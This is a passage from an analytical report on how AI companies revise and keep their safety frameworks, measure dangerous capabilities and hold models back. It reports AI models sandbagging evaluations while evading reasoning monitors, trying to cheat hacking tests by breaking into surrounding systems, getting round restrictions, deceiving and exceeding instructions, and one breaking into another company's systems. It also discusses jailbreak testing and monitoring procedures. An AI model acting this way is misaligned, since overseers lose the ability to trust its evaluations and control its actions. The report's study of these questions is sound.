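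Habryka thinks the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking a promise. These positions are compatible because if a company faced no consequences whenever it had a good reason to break its word, its promises would constrain it no more than its own judgement about what was best at the time. Habryka also objects to Bowman's description of the change as a search for the firm commitments with the most leverage, because a company still experimenting with its commitments has not made firm ones.

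### What version 3 added

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with more public reporting. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep centralised records of critical development work that AI can search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments and that it will grade its progress in public. Its regular Risk Reports cover the models it sells and any internal model that poses significant further risk, and give its reasons for going ahead. When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other leading company explained such decisions in a structured way.

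Each year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a large group of employees can read unredacted Risk Reports. But Anthropic must bring in an independent reviewer for a Risk Report only if the model is highly capable and the company thinks it has heavily redacted the report. In most cases, Anthropic sets the goal, measures the progress and decides what the public may read.

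These additions help outsiders see what the company does and would make a quiet breach harder, but they would not stop a launch. Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway, with an explanation. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same reaction as a broken promise to pause. They also say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

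By 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy. In the most relevant addition, made in April, Anthropic said it might pause in situations the policy does not list, which every company is already free to do. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, about two months before it said its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The new version was stricter in some ways. OpenAI had previously given a single sentence to the danger that a model might act harmfully on its own, but now required safeguards against this before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber abilities.

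OpenAI also dropped a poor way of testing its safeguards. Under the old plan, it would add safeguards to a model and repeat its tests for dangerous abilities. The model would tend to score as safe, because safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question. But a determined attacker tries many jailbreaks, and one success may be enough. Under the revised framework, OpenAI assesses whether the safeguards hold up against such attempts.

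Other changes reduced the company's duties. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. It now seeks outside review only if it decides that a deployment warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

OpenAI also dropped its promise to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse. An ordinary model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to answer, but someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Only tests of a fine-tuned version show what the model could then do. The reviewer says OpenAI had ignored this promise too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out at the time that OpenAI had left the change off its list of revisions.

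OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, which the reviewer thought was right. Fortune (2025) cited research from Cornell and MIT that found conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. This shows that chatbots can persuade people, but not necessarily in harmful ways. The revision also introduced the competitor clause. The reviewer approved of OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than any careless rival, but didn't trust the company to keep it. The reviewer also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

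### OpenAI's change of August 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a model that reached the upper threshold, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not say what those safeguards would be. On 6 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It then had to write the requirements when it already had the model, which advance commitments are supposed to prevent.

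OpenAI added restrictions, whereas the critics' argument implies a lenient result. The company says that, besides pausing training, it required stronger isolation for work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Top-priority alarms from the monitors go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company said the work had caused great cost and delays.

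OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. Training and tests that met the new security requirements went ahead, and the others waited. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt development depends on what counts as having specified adequate safeguards, which OpenAI decided for itself. It acted a few weeks after its model had broken into another company's systems, when appearing careless would have been unusually damaging. This is good evidence that a company will tighten its rules after an accident, but weaker evidence about what the same company would do with a dangerous model and no accident.

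OpenAI was still using its framework's existing thresholds when it classed Astra as Critical in September, although press reports described its August plan to "evolve" the framework as a rewrite. In its September guidelines for safety cases, OpenAI called them an aspiration because it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Since then, the old approach has given way mostly to working procedures. Under the three-stage system OpenAI described in November, for example, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Research jobs must stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, 日本時事新聞 reported. If OpenAI gives them access, outsiders can test a procedure like this more easily than a promise to reduce risk sufficiently. But the 35-second limit helps only if someone decides to order a halt.

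Who makes that decision became less clear during the summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for each subject.

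That arrangement may bring the people who assess a danger closer to the engineers who can fix it. But it may also leave no single team that has all the information or can be held responsible for a missed warning. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra only days after the reported change, so the reorganisation evidently did not prevent restraint in that case.

### Reports that came late or not at all

A company can also break its rule without changing it. This is easiest to see in safety reports, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its report. At the White House in July 2023, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that promised to publish a report with every significant new model.

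OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate one. The next day the company published its revised framework, which applies to every frontier model it plans to release. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 posed no new danger, since the company already had more capable reasoning models. But OpenAI itself decided that no report was needed, and without one outsiders had little to check that decision against.

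Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short report about three weeks later. Google said the early release was experimental, but that label did not make the model any harder to misuse. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had finished its tests before the release. If it had, it could have published at least the main results that day. Otherwise, the public was using the model before Google knew the results.

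xAI was later still. It had published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and published both the report and the framework in August. By then customers had been using Grok 4 for about six weeks. Researchers at competing laboratories criticised the omission publicly, which may have helped to bring the report out.

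None of these cases proves that a company released a dangerous model, but they are informative because publishing a report is much easier than delaying a release by several months. Critics expect companies to keep the promises that are easy to keep, yet three companies were late in keeping such a promise or found a reason not to keep it. The most likely explanation is the speed of releases, since staff preparing a launch can postpone a document more easily than the launch itself. The review of OpenAI's framework says that the company had in the past rushed its evaluations to avoid delaying a release, so even a report published on time can be based on hurried testing.

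### How researchers score the pledges

Single cases can mislead, so several groups have scored companies more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed list of observable actions and uses public evidence to score 16 companies against it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent.

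The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is discouraging for deployment gates, because someone who steals the weights can use the model even if the company withholds it.

But the study measures what companies disclose. A company may have good security that it does not describe, or may describe security that nobody outside has checked. In its February 2025 account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break in) and rewards for people who report flaws. To judge how well these work, an outsider would need to know what the testers tried and whether they succeeded. The reviewer of OpenAI's framework asked for that kind of information.

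The Seoul pledges of 2024 are harder to score because they require a document as well as conduct. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published. They used 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so the companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The most common gaps included a lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of clear thresholds for pausing development.

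These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop theirs. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully. The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as documents, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade in its Summer 2026 edition, a few months after dropping its promise to pause. A general grade is weak evidence of whether a company would keep an expensive promise. Judging that would require a record of each time a rule required a delay and what the company then did.

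### Can employees enforce a rule?

Employees are best placed to notice a breach because they see the test results and know what the company decided, but they also depend on the company for their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge conflicts between safety staff and their employer.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information in a published letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

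Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

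OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan reported that the company was no more specific than that. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a break-in or of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a company may have a duty to the people involved not to publish an investigation's findings.

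The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Neither side says that the three had tried to stop a release or had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, so the case does not directly test whether staff can enforce a gate. It does show a weakness in relying on staff to do so. An employee who warns an outside evaluator may have to share confidential information to make the warning useful, and the employer decides whether sharing it was legitimate. The three sent their appeal to committees and advisers that OpenAI had set up.

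A dismissal can also affect the staff who remain, even if it was justified. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communication about their case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have a stake in the dispute, but the worry is plausible. When a company gives no details, its other employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious ones will probably say less.

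The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin work. The arrangements include protocols for talking with employees, handling disputes and publishing findings. If they work well, employees will have an approved way to raise concerns with someone OpenAI doesn't employ.

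OpenAI has also made some promises to people who can enforce them. When it changed its corporate structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI can't drop this duty by publishing a new version of its framework, but the directors could still decide that releasing a model early served the mission.

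## Whether a threshold can be measured before the next model arrives

Even a company that intends to keep its rule has to find out before launch whether a model has reached the threshold. For computer hacking, that can take a few weeks. For biological weapons, the largest laboratory trial so far took almost eight months from its first session to publication, and the answer was still unclear.

### Passing a test proves less than failing it

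The quick tests that companies run first, such as written questions about virology, are better at ruling out a danger than at proving one. A model that answers every question correctly may still be of little use to a beginner, who also needs equipment, laboratory skill and enough knowledge to notice bad advice.

Failing such a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon. Of the models with that ability, 99 per cent would pass the test, but so would 80 per cent of the models without it. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 24 per cent, so the company can no longer reassure anyone even though it has hardly any evidence of danger.

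Quick tests were useful while models did worse than experts. That changed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). By February 2026, Anthropic had found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer use these tests to argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but they weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

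Giving the questions to people who have a model to help them is a step closer to real misuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, using biology problems they could solve at a computer. After statistical adjustment, AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, often close to expert level or beyond it. The one exception was a long-form virology test, where the two groups scored about the same. These gains are large, but the study didn't test whether novices could carry out the laboratory work that real misuse would require.

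### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic therefore supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real cells and chemicals. It did not name the trial, but the description fits one that a group called Active Site had published six days earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, was one of that trial's funders.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use both AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers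 that normally block dangerous biology.

The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they made a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The researchers gave each participant a goal but no instructions, and did not say which of the materials in stock they would need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

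| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could have missed quite a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete them. With the completion rates they got, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 per cent to roughly 12 per cent.

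The partial results looked better for AI. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

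This is useful evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into virologists in two months. It doesn't show which side of a threshold the models were on, partly because the thresholds aren't numerical. OpenAI's High threshold refers to meaningful help for a novice, and Anthropic's to significant help. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on whether a 1.4-fold effect is meaningful, so even a trial with thousands of participants might leave the company to decide whether its model had crossed the threshold.

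### How many models arrive before an answer

According to METR, four new frontier models launched during the trial. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The result therefore reflects a changing mix of models, and participants had Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days.

The sessions spanned 57 days, and another 180 days passed before publication. If a new model appeared every 38 days, as in the longer of the two release gaps from autumn 2026, one would arrive during the sessions and six in total before publication. At the rate METR counted, the total would be about sixteen. If researchers had started a trial on the same schedule on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, they would publish on 28 April 2027, more than five months after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. A company that helps to run a trial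 could presumably see the results before the public does, but not before the sessions end.

Preparation took even longer. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a company that raises tens of billions. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such studies well, and expects later ones to be quicker to set up now that somebody has run one.

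METR suggests running a trial of several models at once perhaps twice a year, rather than one for every release, and using the results to check whether the quick tests measure what they should. If a company released a new model every 38 days, about five would come out between trials. The company would release them based on the quick tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial gave a worse result. METR accepts that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

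The trial also tested only novices. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's higher threshold in biology largely concern what experts could do with a model, and trials with experts would be much harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit scarce specialists, decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before, and supervise work that could be dangerous.

### Errors that make a model look weaker or stronger

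People may fail to use a model's full capabilities. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model find the problem. A malicious group could spend longer learning to use the model, or wait for somebody to build better tools around it. Writing about OpenAI's first framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz argued that no team of testers, however skilled, can find everything that internet users eventually will.

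The trial also has errors in the other direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt most tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to find the supplies, set up the equipment and make every stage work in sequence. So the trial may understate what a practised user could get from a model while overstating how close a novice is to a weapon.

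A model can distort a capability test by deliberately doing badly (known as sandbagging), and so appear to be below a threshold it has passed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra had more control over that text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a company that relies on a low score to justify releasing a model needs to rule out sandbagging, and OpenAI's monitors could not reliably do that.

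A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking problems and left tempting ways to cheat by breaking into the systems around the test. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This result is very encouraging if Astra treated the problems as real, but it would mean much less if Astra had recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, examines that possibility separately.

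The model that customers use may differ from the one the company tested. Further training can add abilities or weaken refusals. In 2025, testers complained about this, and a *Financial Times* investigation found that OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of the final model, according to Borgmann's summary, *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*.

### Why hacking is quicker to measure

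On 6 August 2026 OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and by 1 September it had confirmed them. There had been no equally clear answer about biological abilities in more than a year, although Anthropic had been applying its precautions for them since May 2025.

Whether a threshold can be measured in time depends mostly on what a tester has to observe. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A tester can give the model a copy of such a system and see whether it breaks in. The test harms nobody, and the result is usually obvious.

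OpenAI first used a quick test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, so the test could not show how far its abilities went. OpenAI also worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. It therefore wrote a new test using 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public too recently to be in the training data. Astra did much better than Sol on the new test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

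Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control. This took less than four weeks and came close to directly demonstrating the ability the threshold describes.

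### Measuring a model's help with AI research

The threshold for automating AI research is harder to test because it concerns the speed of a whole field or company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, though it rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical in biology, but only a set for High in self-improvement.

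The finding was fairly easy to accept because a High rating in this category requires only protection against theft. A Critical rating could halt development, so a mistake there would matter far more. But a model reaches Critical when it speeds up progress to about five times the 2024 rate, and Anthropic's comparable threshold is two years of progress in one. A company could observe such a speedup directly only by letting it happen. Anyone who wants the answer earlier has to extrapolate from a few weeks of research or from tests on smaller problems.

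A company could also ask its researchers how much faster they work with the model. That would take an afternoon, but people are unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. In the wet-lab trial, participants without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Researchers at an AI company also know that a high answer could lead their employer to hold back the model.

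### How long the testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter and covered both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes got less than a week. One current tester said this was when the company "should be more cautious, not less". Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the same investigation.

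Testing can take less time without getting worse if a company has already tested ten similar models, because it has its questions ready and knows what a normal score looks like. But the sources also described less thorough tests with fewer resources, and some of their complaints were about biological weapons, where quick tests were becoming less useful.

Four days after the report, OpenAI published its revised framework, which uses automated tests for routine releases and occasional "deep dives" by experts to check the tests.

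Automated testing can keep up with frequent releases. A computer can put thousands of questions to each new version overnight and detect a sudden jump in ability, which is valuable when a company releases something every few weeks. But a high score doesn't show how much the model would help a person in a laboratory. If an in-depth study of that question takes eight months, the company may spend those months relying on a test that no longer works.

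In February 2026 METR wrote that companies typically had days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and deploying it. The gap was longer for OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model's abilities, and released it on 3 September, so outsiders who started after the announcement had at most 27 days. The system card includes work by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research on how well the model stays within its limits. However, Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as Critical, and an ordinary update is unlikely to get the same attention.

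### Acting before the answer arrives

When a test doesn't produce a clear result in time, a company can take precautions anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections. It can also start even sooner. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025).

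OpenAI warned that its safeguards could slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that limiting Astra's strongest abilities would also hinder businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems. In biology, filters can flag scientists' harmless questions as suspicious. METR thinks companies can reduce these problems by building safeguards long before they need them, since early use shows where the filters make mistakes.

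A company that assumes, as a precaution, that every new model is dangerous no longer has to measure whether each one crosses the threshold. Its decision to release depends instead on whether the safeguards work, which is often easier to test. The company can run these tests in days, which suits frequent releases better than waiting for a laboratory trial. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Somebody still has to decide whether failing to refuse the other 8.5 per cent is acceptable, given that OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the model's own refusals.

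#### Leaving a margin

Another approach is to set a warning threshold well below the dangerous level. Mowshowitz favoured this because testers cannot find everything. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones.

The margin depends on how fast models improve and how long a full evaluation takes. Suppose an ability doubles every six months. If the evaluation takes eight months, the alarm has to go off at about 40 per cent of the dangerous level, because the ability will grow to two and a half times its starting level in that time. If the evaluation takes one month, the alarm can go off at 89 per cent. Faster evaluations therefore let a company restrict far fewer models that are still safe. Real abilities don't grow this smoothly, and a sudden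 jump could use up the whole margin in one release. In biology, it may be too late to use quick tests as an alarm, because models already pass most of them.

#### Starting during training

A company can also begin testing before the model is finished. This gives it more time without delaying the launch, and it covers dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as the Hugging Face break-in. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI now requires a behavioural evaluation that can block internal use.

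An early result may not hold for the finished model, so a company would have to repeat at least the quick tests after each substantial round of training. Outside testers would also need access to a model that the company considers highly secret. OpenAI said in September that it would let outside organisations assess models during training. The embedded evaluators who started work there in November should be in a better position than testers who receive a finished model a week before its launch.

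#### Asking for a safety case

Under a safety case approach, a company holds back a model until it can argue convincingly that the model is safe enough, so nobody has to prove that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to write such arguments and share what they learned, and suggested that governments could use them to check compliance with future regulation. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, made a similar proposal for Britain's AI Security Institute but acknowledged open questions about how to construct and apply safety cases.

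OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which apply to reinforcement learning on frontier models, are the most detailed version from a company. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. One team writes the case, covering the model's training, isolation and monitoring. Someone outside that team then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

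If staff find a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a flaw in the isolated environment, OpenAI is supposed to pause every affected training run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time. According to 卜, OpenAI was already implementing the guidelines internally.

The individual veto is a safeguard against a majority that wants to launch, though everyone who holds one works for the company. Getting enough evidence is the larger difficulty. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case covers deployment only "in a given context". A new model, or a new use for an old one, can therefore undermine the case, and whoever writes it may have only a few weeks of tests to draw on. If the case depends on the model being unable to help a novice, it needs the same laboratory trial as before. It will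 often be more practical to concede that the model can help and argue that the safeguards will hold.

### Does precaution persuade anyone else?

Anthropic's precautions persuaded others less than it had hoped, partly because the tests were ambiguous. A rival with similar models can run the same quick tests, get the same results and reasonably conclude that nobody has shown that the models are dangerous. Anthropic's decision to add filters anyway gives the rival no new evidence about the models.

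Better evidence can change minds, though not always towards caution. Before learning the results of the wet-lab trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted on average that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of the internet group. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once people had seen the result and one another's forecasts. A careful trial can evidently reduce disagreement about AI, but a government that waits for one will be acting on evidence about last year's models.

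Evidence about hacking should be more persuasive than evidence about biological weapons because outsiders can check it. OpenAI has been reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaws exist without trusting OpenAI's judgement. There is no equally safe way to show that a model can help with a biological weapon.

Companies and governments could agree in advance which result would make them act. METR recommends that companies think about this before the next trial, and the first one provides a baseline. If a later trial found that AI raised completion by 15 percentage points, for example, about 22 per cent of novices would finish instead of 6.6 per cent. The institute's forecasters thought that a fivefold increase would accompany a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A government could decide now what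 it would require in either case, while the result is still unknown and no company has a particular model to defend.

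## Whether companies have held models back

AI companies have held models back about a dozen times since 2022, mostly in the second half of 2026. Only OpenAI's hold on Astra clearly resulted from a capability threshold that the company had written down in advance. The others followed security incidents or export rules, or came from managers who decided that a model or its safeguards weren't good enough.

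A company can stop training a model, keep a finished one from its own staff, limit it to approved customers or cancel its launch. The table lists the known cases, along with one launch where Anthropic applied a threshold without announcing any delay and, for comparison, three delays for ordinary technical reasons. A dash means no particular rival launch is relevant to the case.

| What the company held back | Stated reason | Did a written threshold require it? | How long | Rivals' releases meanwhile | What ended it |
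|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Safety research first | No, none existed | About a year | ChatGPT | Public models had nearly caught up |
| Nothing: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Yes, for safeguards | No announced delay | – | ASL-3 safeguards were ready |
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber abilities | No | About two months, until its successors | OpenAI models rated High in cybersecurity | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
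| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Export controls | No, the law did | Several weeks | Rivals faced restrictions too | Anthropic restored access |
| Staff use of an OpenAI model for long tasks, 2026 | It got round its restrictions | None cited | Not published | – | New tests, training and monitoring |
| Some OpenAI reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | July security incident | No | Two weeks | – | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
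| Parts of Astra's development and its release, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber abilities | Yes | At most 27 days | – | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | The July incident and Astra's abilities | In part | At least 10 days | – | New security and safety requirements |
| Astra's strongest cyber abilities, September 2026 | Misuse | Yes | No end date at launch | – | Gradual access for vetted defenders |
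| Training and testing of OpenAI's best models, 20 September 2026 | Another security incident | No | 11 days | Two Anthropic launches | Training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | Deception and exceeding its instructions | None cited | 50 days, until its successor | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| General release of new Anthropic models, autumn 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers | None cited | Not published | Unknown | Better classifiers, as a condition |
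| Full staff use of an Anthropic model, autumn 2026 | Unfinished testing and monitoring | None cited | Not published | Unknown | Not published |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment | None cited | At least six weeks | GPT-6.2 Astra | Planned start in January |
| Google's Gemini, Meta's Behemoth and xAI's Grok 3, 2023 to 2025 | Weak performance or infrastructure | No | Weeks to months | Several | Better results or a change of plan |

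### From the first Claude to Mythos

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the whole field. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March, saying the gap between its model and those already on sale had narrowed.

No written rule required this, and Anthropic had no paying customers who could leave for a rival, but it gave up a head start. Amodei says more generally that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The benefit to the public is less clear, because ChatGPT started the race for customers anyway, with OpenAI in front. Anthropic now expects much the same result if one company stops alone.

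By May 2025 Anthropic had many customers and a written threshold. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution and released the model on 22 May, 87 days after its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic announced no delay. Advocates of gates hope companies will finish safeguards before they need them, as Anthropic did here. But because the launch went ahead on time, it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have waited if the safeguards had not been ready. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard eight days before the release. Under the old wording, it might have had to either delay the launch or break its own rule.

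OpenAI has handled its High threshold in cybersecurity similarly. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, and it says it strengthened its safeguards with each later launch. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. Reaching a threshold has therefore usually led companies to add safeguards without visibly delaying the release.

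Anthropic kept a finished model, Mythos Preview, from most customers. In April 2026 it limited access to about 40 organisations, even though its policy no longer covered cyber risks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since written that other risks will follow the cyber risks of Mythos-class models, and that biological risks may come soon.

Anthropic later made the restriction a regular part of its product range. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its launch announcement describes as the same underlying model. Any customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This costs a company far less than a delay, since it can sell to both groups from the first day. It also makes public safety depend heavily on Fable's safeguards, because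 anyone who defeats them may get much of what Mythos offers.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

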